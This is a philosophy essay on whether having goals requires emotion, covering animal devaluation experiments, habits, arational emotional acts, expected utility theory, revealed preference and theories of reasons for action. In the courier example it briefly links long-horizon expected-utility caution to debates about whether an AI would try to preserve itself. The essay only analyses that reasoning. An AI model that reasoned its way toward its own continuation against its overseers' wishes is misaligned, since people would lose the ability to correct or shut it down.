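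The second context is the study of animal minds, where "goal-directed" already means that a mental representation of the goal causes the behaviour. Okasha thinks such attributions are probably true of some animals. Scrub jays, for instance, put off hiding food while other birds are watching, and choose places the others can't see. If representations cause much of what humans do, he argues, evolutionary continuity and similar nervous systems give us reason to expect the same in some other species. He also describes the *Portia* spider, which makes long detours to reach its prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. It seems to scan the ground and plan a route, but experiments have shown that it follows a rule based on whether it sees horizontal lines, and that this rule leads it along the most direct path.

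In the third context, evolutionary biologists explain a behaviour by what the whole animal "wants", meaning what the behaviour evolved to achieve. A biologist may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha says that the bee doesn't really want anything, but he defends this way of talking because an organism's traits usually work together towards survival and reproduction, much as a person's actions work together towards her goals. This way of talking fails when the traits don't work together. For example, an ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb helps the parasite, which needs to get into a sheep, but does nothing for the ant.

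The difference between the second and third contexts matters for emotion. Fear presumably evolved because it kept animals alive, but it doesn't follow that a frightened animal has staying alive as a goal. Okasha discusses plankton that rise and sink during the day. They respond mainly to light, but the behaviour probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators. Similarly, an animal may not represent the function that its emotion serves.

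### The devaluation test

Anthony Dickinson, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed two criteria for calling an animal's action goal-directed. The action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, and to whether the action causes that outcome. Okasha thinks the second criterion is too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn that its food now depends on a different action. He prefers to call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible, and he admits that this is vague. It also relies heavily on the observer's judgement, and observers can easily be impressed by behaviour like *Portia*'s. Dickinson's first criterion has the advantage of being directly testable by experiment.

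In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then paired eating one of the foods with illness, which gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the control rats an aversion to the free food. Then they put the rats back with the lever, which no longer delivered anything. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. A later check showed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

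Both groups had acquired a food aversion, so illness in general can't explain why one group pressed less. Because the lever delivered nothing during the test, the rats had no chance to learn from experience that pressing now led to food they disliked. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had separately learned about the food. Hull's formula doesn't predict that one group would press less, because the rats were hungry and nothing had weakened the link between seeing the lever and pressing it.

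Researchers have found that rats trained for much longer keep pressing the lever even after the food has lost its value. They appear to press because the lever is there, which is what psychologists in this field mean by a habit. The type of training also matters. Habits form faster when the reward becomes available after a period of time than when it depends on the number of presses, and rats that have a choice between two responses during training can stay goal-directed even after a lot of practice.

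### A planner and a habit

A simple model shows why the two kinds of control differ. Suppose that pressing a lever yields food with probability 0.8 and that the food is worth 1 to the animal. A planner stores these two numbers separately and multiplies them when it decides, so pressing is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the food becomes worthless, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0 = 0, and the planner stops pressing at once. It also stops if it knows that the lever is disconnected, because the probability of food is then 0.

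A habit stores only one number, a running estimate of how well pressing has paid. After each press, the animal adjusts the estimate by a fraction of the error:

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The stored value rises when a press yields more than that value and falls when it yields less. After long training with this lever, it hovers around 0.8. When the food becomes worthless, the stored value is still about 0.8, because nothing in it refers to food. It falls only as the animal presses the lever and receives something worth 0. With α at 0.1, the first such press lowers it to 0.72 and the second to 0.648. It takes seven presses to fall below half its original value and 22 to fall below a tenth.

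| | Planner's value for pressing | Habit's value for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the food loses its value | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Immediately afterwards | 0 | 0.8 |
| After 7 unrewarding presses | 0 | 0.38 |
| After 22 unrewarding presses | 0 | 0.08 |

Pressing a lever that delivers no food also gives a reward of 0, so during the devaluation test a habit would fade at the same rate in rats that still like the food and in rats that don't. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from knowledge of the outcome. The planner changes its behavior instantly only if it knows what the food is now worth, and real rats may first have to taste the food again, a process called incentive learning.

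Neither calculation includes a feeling, but both require a number for the food's value, and the model doesn't specify where that number comes from. In the rat experiment, illness changed that value. A defender of Galef can reasonably say that the rats stopped wanting the food because it had come to disgust them, and that planning only extended this change to their lever pressing. So the devaluation test can show that an animal has a goal, but not whether the goal came from affect.

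### Habits in people

Human habits usually begin with goals. Carden and Wood (2018) explain that people who repeat an action in the same setting while pursuing a goal come to associate the setting with the action. This association can persist after the action stops serving the goal. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) give the example of a professor, perhaps thinking about his research, who tries to enter his building by the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. He still has the goal of getting to his office, and when he notices his mistake he goes to another entrance.

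Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce such habits in the laboratory by giving people more practice. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues found only one earlier experiment that had done it. In that study, 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks and then ate as much as they wanted of one. Those who had trained for three days were less likely than those who had trained for one day to cut back on pressing for the snack they were now tired of.

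De Wit's team then tried five times to get a similar effect and failed each time. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that no more shocks would come there, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for that wrist. Students with more training were no more likely to press it. A second version used loud noises and a third used a computer task with rewards.

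The remaining two experiments copied the snack study. In the Dutch one, participants with one day of training had pressed about 2,100 times on average, and those with three days about 11,400 times. After eating their fill of popcorn or M&Ms, each group reduced its pressing for that snack, relative to the other snack, by about 1.4 presses a second. In a test under time pressure, people responded on average to about 22 of the 27 signals for the snack they still wanted and to fewer than three of the 27 for the other. People who had trained longer were more likely to say they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. An action can evidently feel automatic and still depend on what the person wants.

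These failures don't show that people lack habits. De Wit and colleagues point out that longer training might have worked, and that participants in all five experiments made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted. In the two snack experiments, participants were also told every day that they didn't have to keep pressing, which may have kept their goals in mind. Three days is also very little compared with the professor's years of using one door.

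Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) had a similar result in a larger study, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*. They repeated the snack experiment in four laboratories with more than 300 people, using an analysis registered in advance, and found no statistically significant effect of the amount of training at any site. They also found that people who reported little stress seemed to start out goal-directed and become habitual with practice, while highly stressed people already behaved habitually after moderate training. They had not planned this second test in advance, so the finding needs confirmation. If it holds up, affect can change whether people act on their goals, which is different from giving them goals.

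Failing the test is also hard to interpret, because people who fail may have strong habits or may be bad at planning, and the test alone doesn't show which. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a further difficulty about some earlier human experiments. Using alternative tests, it found that people knew about the outcomes, and that this knowledge could have controlled their apparently habitual responses. Someone who keeps responding after a change may therefore have a goal that the experimenter hasn't thought of, such as finishing the task or doing what she thinks the experimenter expects.

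### Following your feelings

Choosing the busier of two restaurants in a town you don't know is a heuristic. The rule serves your goal of eating well, but you don't want to sit in a crowd for its own sake. If you learned that a coach party had filled the busy restaurant, you would stop relying on the rule but still want to eat well.

"Follow your feelings" can work in the same way. Consider a magistrate who has learned to trust her gut about whether witnesses are lying. Her goal is to reach the right verdict. If a review of her old cases showed that her gut had done no better than chance, she would have good reason to ignore it, but she would want the right verdict as much as ever. This would make no sense if her feeling about a witness defined what she was trying to achieve. So Nesov was right that taking cues from emotion can be a heuristic, and the fact that people consult their feelings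 is not enough to show that those feelings determine their goals.

The magistrate may care passionately about justice, so the example doesn't show that her goal is free of emotion. Following one's feelings also isn't always a heuristic. A romantic might think that the best life is one led by feeling, and carry on even after learning that it would make him poorer, lonelier and less happy. Following his feelings is a final goal for him, whereas the magistrate would give up the same rule if she learned that it didn't serve justice.

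A rule can also serve a purpose that isn't the goal of whoever follows it. *Portia*'s rule about horizontal lines gets the spider to its prey, but the experiments don't show that the spider represents the catch as an outcome. If it doesn't, natural selection explains why the spider has the rule, and the spider simply follows it.

### Emotional actions that seem to have no goal

In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse drew attention to actions that people take out of emotion, with no apparent purpose. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) lists her examples, which include kicking a door in anger, jumping up and down for joy, gouging holes in a photograph of someone you hate, and rolling around in your dead wife's clothes out of grief. Hursthouse called such actions arational. She argued that people do them intentionally but not for a reason, and wouldn't do them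 without the emotion.

Hursthouse was arguing against the Humean model of action, on which every intentional action comes from a desire together with a belief that the action is a means to satisfying it. She considered two ways of fitting her cases into this model. The widower might want to express his grief, or he might want pleasure and expect to get it from the clothes. She thought neither was generally true.

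The philosopher Michael Smith replied that she had missed an obvious candidate. The widower wants to roll around in his wife's clothes, and he believes he can do so by doing just what he is doing. Smith admitted that this explanation is "distinctly unsatisfying" until we add that the man is grieving, but he thought grief only explains where the desire came from.

Smith's reply makes a claim that we can check, though it can look like a trick because one could invent a desire to match any action. If the widower has the goal of rolling in those clothes, he should look for the key when he finds the wardrobe locked, and lose interest if he learns that the clothes belong to someone else. That seems quite likely. A man who has just stubbed his toe on a door is less likely to go looking for it if somebody has taken it off its hinges. Smith's reply may therefore be right about the widower but not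 about the door.

Peter Goldie thought some of these desires too strange to leave unexplained, such as Jane's desire, out of hatred, to damage a photograph of Joan. He argued that Jane really wants to scratch out Joan's eyes, but holds back because she is civilised and imagines doing it instead. Scarantino and Nielsen object that Jane could imagine this and still leave the photograph alone. A desire to damage the photograph would explain why she acts, but that returns to Smith's account. They also note that Goldie gave up on explaining actions like kicking a table, which don't symbolise anything. They think some of these actions pursue the emotion's goal, while others resemble what animals do when something thwarts their motives or two motives conflict.

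Wiegman supports Hursthouse's side with experiments on displaced aggression. Psychologists provoked half the participants by making them solve hard anagrams to jarring music while an irritated voice told them to speak up. An assistant who had no part in the provocation then either behaved faultlessly or made some reading mistakes and politely reported that the participant had scored below average. The participants then rated the assistant, believing that their ratings would affect her chances of a summer internship. Only people who had experienced both the provocation and the assistant's mistakes gave her bad ratings.

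Wiegman argues that this pattern is hard to explain by a goal. If anger gave people the goal of regaining status, the provoked participants would also have marked down the faultless assistant. If anger produces whatever goal fits each case, the explanation is empty. He suggests that anger works through two mechanisms that needn't share information. One moves the person to act against whatever seems to be in the way. The other registers what would end the anger, such as an apology from the person who caused it. No single representation both selects the behaviour and determines when it should stop, so on his account the behaviour has no goal.

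Wiegman considers the objection that moving against someone is itself the goal. Angry people in experiments of this kind find different ways to do it, depending on what the experimenter allows. They give bad ratings, put more hot sauce in a stranger's food or choose a louder blast of noise. Wiegman accepts that they select these actions for their effect on the target, but he compares this with a man on an aimless walk, who places each foot carefully without having any destination.

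Comparing harming the assistant's chances to placing a foot on a dry stone concedes a lot, because both are goals, even if small ones. The participants may have had no larger aim and may not have known what would calm them down, but they could still have had this goal. Wiegman's condition about stopping concerns whether people would have carried on after they had done the damage, and the experiment doesn't show this because it recorded only one set of ratings.

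A version of the devaluation test would be more informative. Suppose the experimenters told half of the angry participants, just before they filled in the form, that the internship had already gone to someone else. If the bad ratings disappeared, the participants had been trying to harm the assistant's chances, and anger had given them a goal they didn't have an hour earlier. If the ratings stayed just as harsh, harming the assistant's chances couldn't have been their goal.

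Moors traces emotional behaviour to goals, so she would expect to find one in this experiment. But even a clear result in her favour would not settle Galef's claim that goals require emotion, because it would show only that anger can produce a goal. A participant who felt no anger might give the assistant the same bad rating because her own brother had applied for the internship.

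## Preference and expected utility without feeling

The planner in the lever-pressing model multiplied the probability of food by a number representing the food's value. Decision theory extends this calculation to all choices. It identifies the best option given an agent's beliefs and preferences, and it makes no assumptions about feelings. Decision theorists could agree with Galef that reasons to act require a ranking of outcomes, but their theory doesn't require the ranking to come from feeling.

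### From a ranking to a number

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats preferring one option to another as judging the first more desirable or more worthy of choice. McGinn's unemotional Spock could have such preferences, since he judges some outcomes better than others.

Suppose a woman prefers a week in Lisbon to a week in Leeds, and a week in Leeds to a week at home. We could write down 3 for Lisbon, 2 for Leeds and 1 for home, but 100, 2 and 1 would express the same order. The choice of numbers matters when she faces a gamble. If a coin toss will either send her to Lisbon or keep her at home, the average is 2 on the first scale, the same as Leeds, and 50.5 on the second, far above Leeds. We can't tell which scale to use from her ranking alone.

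The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, solved this problem by asking what risks an agent would accept. Call Lisbon A, Leeds B and home C. Offer the woman a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with some probability and C otherwise. If the probability of A is 0.99, she takes the gamble, and if it is 0.1, she goes to Leeds. Somewhere in between, she is indifferent. Suppose this happens at 0.7. If we set the value of A at 1 and the value of C at 0, the gamble is worth

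0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

and since she is indifferent between the gamble and B, B is worth 0.7 as well. If she had been indifferent at 0.2, Leeds would have been worth only 0.2, not much better than staying at home.

These numbers are utilities. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

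According to the standard theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility.

### Four conditions on preference

The holiday example assumed that the woman values a gamble at its average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that this follows from four conditions, or axioms, on her preferences.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she ranks Lisbon at least as high as Leeds, and Leeds at least as high as home, she also ranks Lisbon at least as high as home. A person who breaks this rule can lose money through her own choices. If she prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee and tea to cocoa, she will swap her tea for coffee and her coffee for cocoa, and then pay 10p to get the tea back. After twenty rounds she has her original tea and has lost £2.

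Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This means that no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse every gamble that risks it, however small the chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who think they would never risk their lives for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever two gambles have in common. If she prefers going to Leeds to staying home, she must also prefer a coin toss between Leeds and some prize to a coin toss between home and the same prize.

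We can find utilities such that an agent always ranks gambles by their expected utility if and only if her preferences meet all four conditions. The conditions concern only how her preferences fit together, so a being that felt nothing or a very emotional person could meet them.

Feelings may help to explain why people break the axioms of expected utility theory. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that has been a problem for the theory ever since. In one version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many choose the chance of $2,500. The two problems differ only in the remaining 66 per cent of cases,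 when people get $2,400 in the first problem and nothing in the second, whichever option they choose. Under the independence axiom, this difference should not affect which option they prefer.

One explanation is that people expect to regret ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for sure. An agent incapable of regret would not have this motive, but it might break the condition anyway. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative theory adds a measure of how willing an agent is to trade a chance of something good for a risk of something bad. This willingness is an attitude to risk itself, and an agent could have it without feeling anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences.

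### What the numbers measure

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli thought of utility as having a measurable intensity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed only preferences between gambles, and their numbers carry less information than they seem to. Multiply every utility in the holiday example by 4 and add 1. Lisbon goes from 1 to 5, Leeds from 0.7 to 3.8, and home from 0 to 1. The gamble is now worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, still the same as Leeds. In general, we can replace every utility u with a × u + b, where a is any positive number. Because the probabilities of an option's outcomes add up to 1, its expected utility changes in the same way:

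new EU = a × old EU + b

The options therefore stay in the same order, and no choice changes.

Changing the scale doesn't make the woman feel four times as strongly about Lisbon. Nor does she want Leeds 70 per cent as much as Lisbon, since Leeds has 76 per cent of Lisbon's number on the new scale. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, say that most economists would not consider it meaningful to call one utility twice as large as another.

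However we rescale the utilities, Leeds stays 70 per cent of the way from home to Lisbon. We found this proportion by asking what risks the woman would take, and two people can agree about that while feeling very differently. So the proportion doesn't necessarily measure the relative strength of her feelings, though a defender of Galef might say it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people with identical preferences over holidays, including gambles. The options range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them, and from bad to quite bad for the other. Someone who felt nothing about any of the holidays, and ranked them by how much they would help her research, could also have the same utilities.

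### The cautious courier

Imagine a courier who values only the delivery of letters, whoever delivers them, so his utility is the number delivered. He can reach one extra house by crossing an icy bridge. If he gets across, he will deliver 101 letters, but there is a 5 per cent chance that he will fall and die, and then none will arrive. If he takes the long way round, he will deliver 100 for certain.

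Bridge: 0.95 × 101 + 0.05 × 0 = 95.95

Detour: 1 × 100 = 100

He takes the detour. Someone watching might think he was afraid of the ice, but the calculation doesn't include fear or any value he places on his own life. His death matters only because the letters would go undelivered.

He would behave differently from a frightened man if the circumstances changed. He crosses whenever the chance of death is below 1 in 101, so he would accept a 0.5 per cent risk of dying to deliver one more letter. If a colleague was sure to recover the bag and finish the round, all 101 letters would arrive even if he died crossing. He would then cross even at 5 per cent, while a frightened man would probably still hesitate.

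The courier becomes much more careful if he thinks further ahead. Suppose he expects to deliver 100 letters a day for another 1,000 days, and nobody could replace him. Dying today would now cost 100,000 future letters as well. The bridge is worth 0.95 × 100,101, or about 95,096 letters, and the detour is worth 100,100. He wouldn't cross for one extra letter unless the risk of death was below about 1 in 100,000. He might seem to love life intensely, but this caution would vanish if the post office found a replacement. (The dispute over whether an AI would try to preserve itself concerns reasoning of this kind.)

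He might also be averse to risk about the letters themselves, in the sense economists usually have in mind. If every letter added the same utility, he would be indifferent between 100 letters for certain and a coin toss between 200 and none, because the averages are equal. But if each extra letter added less utility than the one before, he would take the certain 100. The lower value of his second hundred letters would fully explain his caution.

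Galef's defender can accept all of this. We stipulated that the courier values delivered letters, and she can reply that a real courier couldn't value them without feeling. The example shows that caution doesn't require fear, but it leaves open whether the final goal behind the caution requires some other feeling.

### Total indifference

For Galef's imagined "Meh!" person, every outcome has the same utility, say 5. Every option then has an expected utility of 5, because any average of fives is 5. A decision-theoretic reason for choosing an option is that it does better than the alternatives by the agent's own beliefs and preferences. No option does better than any other here, so Galef is right that this person has no such reason to do anything.

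Doing nothing, such as lying on the sofa, is also one of her options, and it too has an expected utility of 5. She therefore has no more reason to stay there than to get up and paint the ceiling. If we picture her lying still, we are probably assuming that she finds effort unpleasant or prefers to rest, in which case she isn't totally indifferent. Expected utility theory doesn't predict what she will do, so her behavior depends on something else, such as a habit, a reflex or a friend who pulls her up by the arm. So Nesov was right to reject the idea that an AI without emotions would do nothing, even if such an AI would be indifferent to everything.

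The indifferent person could still have beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed that an agent considers one event more likely than another if she would rather stake a prize on it. The indifferent person doesn't care whether she wins the prize, so she would just as soon bet on ten heads in a row as on a single head. By Savage's definition she considers these equally likely, although she may know that they aren't. Eriksson and Hájek have raised this problem for the definition, and Savage excludes such people from his theory by requiring that the agent prefer at least one option to another. If we reject his definition, as this case suggests we should, Galef can keep her claim that someone who cared about nothing could reason superbly.

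Indifference also differs from being unable to compare. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds £1 to the salary, but someone who can't compare them may still be unable to choose after the raise. If losing all feeling left a person unable to compare outcomes, her ranking would have gaps rather than ties, and she would violate the completeness condition. Many philosophers don't think this would make her irrational, since they hold that rationality constrains only the judgements a person actually makes, but she would still be short of reasons for action.

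An agent can be indifferent to almost everything and still have many reasons to act. The courier doesn't mind whether he is warm, popular or even alive. Yet he has reason to check the ice, mend his boots and eat breakfast, because his one preference, together with his beliefs, supports each of these actions.

### Are preferences more than choices?

Economists who follow the revealed-preference approach derive an agent's preferences from its choices. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* describes, a shopper who spends her whole budget on one basket of goods counts as ranking it at least as high as every other basket she could have afforded. Her utilities just record these rankings. But if the courier's utilities are only a record of what he chooses, they can't explain why he took the detour.

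Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, pointed out that on these definitions anyone whose choices are consistent maximises his own utility, whether he is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". He called this a "remarkably mute theory" because it explains behaviour by preferences and then defines preferences by behaviour. He allowed that the theory isn't meaningless, since inconsistent choices would violate it, but it is hard to test. A person who chooses tea over coffee today and coffee over tea tomorrow seems inconsistent, but she may have wanted a change, or her tastes may have altered. Inferring a hidden feeling from every choice raises the same difficulty, since the explanation fits whatever the person does.

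Sen also objected to using one ranking for too many purposes. Economists expected the same ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks should be done and describe what he chooses. A person with no use for these distinctions, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". The woman who went to the drainage meeting needs at least two rankings, because the sofa came first for her comfort but the meeting came first in her view of what she ought to do. Sen wanted economists to account for commitment, which can lead people to act for something other than their own interests, such as their class or community. He proposed replacing single rankings with a richer structure that included rankings of rankings. For instance, the woman might rank acting on her promises above acting on her comfort.

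Sen distinguished commitment from sympathy. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the difference lies in the reason that motivates a choice, not in how much welfare the person expects from it. If so, we can't tell whether sympathy or commitment moved the woman just from the fact that she went to the meeting. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, also denies that we can sensibly define preferences by the benefit a person expects for herself.

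According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. Thoma and Vredenburgh, however, have recently defended revealed preference for use in empirical economics. Savage's theory gives the majority view some support because it requires preferences over acts that nobody could perform, such as taking a stroll that leaves you soaked by rain whether or not it rains. If people have such preferences, they can't have revealed them by choosing.

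Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind. Their opponents are behaviourists, who treat them as ways of redescribing behaviour, and in particular the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics". Dietrich and List reply that even if choices were the only evidence economists could use, a theory could still be about something else, just as palaeobiologists use fossils to study how life evolved. Their main argument has three premises:

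1. Our best theories of economic decision-making include states that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In a normal science, we should provisionally treat whatever our best theories include as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

According to one argument, we should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real. The argument is only as good as the theories it relies on, and the choices people make in Allais's problems are a reason to doubt that the simplest of these theories describes people accurately. A behaviourist could also object that a theory may predict choices well even if the preferences it posits are just a convenient device.

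Sen's example of a dinner guest, which Dietrich and List discuss, is more persuasive. The guest takes the medium apple when he can choose between a large, a medium and a small one, but he takes the small apple when the large one is gone. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness, or he may want his hosts to think well of him. Both explanations fit what he did, but the two motives could lead to different choices later. If he only wanted his hosts' good opinion, he might take the large apple once they had left the room. Presumably there was already a fact about which explanation was right before anyone thought of this test.

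*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a critical reply to Dietrich and List, denies that there is a sharp distinction between the two camps. It argues that if we identify mental states by the roles they play, claims about them reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. Even if that is right, such claims can explain more than a list of past choices can. For instance, knowing whether planning or habit controls a rat's lever pressing tells us why the rat stops or continues after the reward is devalued, even if it would have pressed equally often beforehand in either case.

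Neither view of preference supports Galef. If preferences only summarise choices, an agent needs no feelings to have them, but having them doesn't show that it has goals either. We could describe a thermostat as giving the highest utility to a room at 20 degrees, although Wiegman gave good reasons to deny that it has a goal. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue more generally that we can't use theorems of this kind to determine an agent's utilities or to justify maximising expected utility. On the other view, preferences are real mental states. Dietrich and List identify them by their role in motivating action and deliberately set aside what it feels like to have them, so a preference could play that role with or without any feeling.

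### Where preferences come from

Galef complains that the Spock model doesn't explain where goals come from. The same complaint applies to expected utility theory, which takes the courier's preference for delivered letters as given. Many social scientists leave the question out on purpose. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, social scientists commonly define rationality narrowly, without addressing what people ought to want.

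According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theory lacks the concepts to describe an agent's reasons for its preferences. (David Lewis did use it to argue that beliefs about what is good can't by themselves motivate us, but his critics dispute the proof.) Dietrich and List have tried to supply those concepts with a framework in which an agent's preferences depend on the properties it sees in each option. A traveller might prefer Lisbon to Leeds because Lisbon is warm and by the sea. This helps explain her preference, but we can then ask why she values warmth in a city, and a defender of Galef will answer that she enjoys it.

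That may well be true of the traveller. The courier's preference could also have begun with a feeling, if he was once overjoyed to get a letter and has wanted everyone to get theirs ever since. Another courier might have picked up the same preference from years of training, without enjoying any of it. If both now value only delivered letters and have the same beliefs about the ice, they will both take the detour, and we can't work out from their utilities which of them was ever happy about the post.

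## The agent's reasons, physical causes and evolutionary origins

If you asked either courier why he took the detour, he would cite the ice. How he came to value delivered letters is a different question. Galef's claim that we have goals only because we have emotions could answer either question, and arguments about it often mix the two. Explanations from brain science and evolution add to the confusion, because each can seem to be the real explanation behind whatever reason a person gives.

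### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into believing that she is unfaithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to distinguish explanatory reasons from normative and motivating ones. Othello has no normative reason to kill Desdemona, because nothing counts in favour of it. She is faithful, and infidelity would hardly count in favour of murder anyway. His motivating reason, that she has been unfaithful, is false and so can't explain the killing. The fact that he believes it does explain the killing, and is therefore an explanatory reason. Othello doesn't consider this fact as he decides, because he is thinking about Desdemona's conduct and not his own state of mind.

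Othello's jealousy also helps to explain why he kills Desdemona, but on this usage it isn't his motivating reason, because he doesn't weigh it as a consideration. Her supposed betrayal is his reason both for wanting to kill her and for doing it. The usage is partly stipulative, according to the encyclopedia, and some philosophers do count goals or desires as motivating reasons. The distinction is useful whatever terms we use, because "he was jealous" and "she had betrayed him" are both natural answers to why he did it, but only the betrayal is something Othello could have investigated before he acted.

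Occasionally, someone's reason for acting is a fact about his own mind. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who decides to see his doctor because he is convinced that the Security Services are pursuing him. He is acting on the fact that he has this belief, since he would go into hiding if he were thinking about the pursuers.

An emotion can cause an action without being the agent's reason for it. Showing that fear or love led to a decision explains the decision, but it doesn't yet show that the person's reason was a fact about her fear or love.

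### Davidson on reasons and causes

When the American philosopher Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his colleagues thought that a reason couldn't be a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On the older view, this sentence makes sense of Gilbert's kneeling but doesn't cite his decision as a cause of it. One argument for that view was that reasons justify actions, whereas ordinary causes, such as a gust of wind, don't justify anything.

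Davidson replied that the same thing could do both jobs. As Lepore and Ludwig put his position, an agent's reasons justify the action at least minimally from the agent's own point of view, and they also bring it about. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason.
2. The reason counts in favour of the action just as much whether or not she acts on it.
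3. So acting for a reason takes more than having a reason that favours what one does.
4. The best account of the extra element is that her having the reason caused her to act.

Suppose a woman hoovers early in the morning. She won't have time later, and she knows the noise will annoy her inconsiderate neighbour. She may have both reasons but act on only one. If she would have hoovered at the same hour with the neighbour away on holiday, but would have slept in had her afternoon been free, then she hoovered early because she wouldn't have time later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents the heart of Davidson's case as the claim that only causation distinguishes the reason she acted on from the others she had.

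The argument depends on step 4, which is an inference to the best explanation. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, says his main argument is that there is no real alternative, so a good alternative would undermine it. Davidson also saw that causation isn't enough. He later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the other man to fall, but he didn't drop him on purpose. Stampe's tennis player, whose nerves cause the double fault he dreads, is in a similar position. Reasons must therefore cause actions in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that way is.

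Many philosophers now reject another part of his theory, that an agent's reason is a pair of mental states, roughly a desire and a belief. They point out that Othello acts on something about Desdemona rather than about his own mental states. They can still accept most of the causal story by saying that Othello's reason is what he believes, and that his believing it helps to cause his action.

If Davidson was right about causation, a physical explanation of an action doesn't compete with the agent's reason. He held that mental events are physical events, although he denied that strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. Gilbert may still have knelt in order to propose even if a neuroscientist can trace his kneeling to activity in his motor cortex. Likewise, learning which brain regions are active during jealousy would not show that Othello lacked reasons for what he did, although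 his reasons were bad.

### Dennett's three stances

Another American philosopher, Daniel Dennett, asked how we predict what things will do. Suppose a friend offers to take a woman across a bay in a small boat. She looks at the waves, says "I don't want to die", and stays on the quay. In principle, we could have predicted this by using the laws of physics to calculate the motion of every particle in her body. Dennett calls this method the physical stance, but nobody could apply it to a whole person.

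From the design stance, we assume that something will work as it is supposed to. You can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven, even if you have never looked inside one. In the same way, a physiologist could predict that the sight of the waves will make the woman's heart race and her muscles tense. These predictions fail when the mechanism is broken.

The intentional stance treats the woman as an agent who does what makes sense given her beliefs and desires. She believes the boat may sink and wants to go on living, so she will stay ashore. It also lets us predict what she would do in cases nobody has observed. She will probably refuse a canoe as well, but she might happily take the car ferry. Dennett's standard example is a chess computer, whose moves you can often predict by asking what a good player in its position would do, without knowing anything about its program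 or circuits.

Explanations from all three stances can be true of the same woman at once. Dennett goes further and holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires, if only very simple ones, and he was willing to include thermostats. The stricter definition of a goal requires more than successful prediction, as the *Portia* spider showed.

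When we take the design stance, we trace a clock's function to its maker's purpose, but we trace the function of a racing heart to natural selection, which works without any purpose.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished causes within an animal's life from causes in its ancestry. He asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had begun its journey south on the night of 25 August. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass came through that night. These are proximate causes, which act on or within the individual bird. In addition, warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so selection had favoured birds whose genes made them leave in time. Mayr called this kind of cause ultimate.

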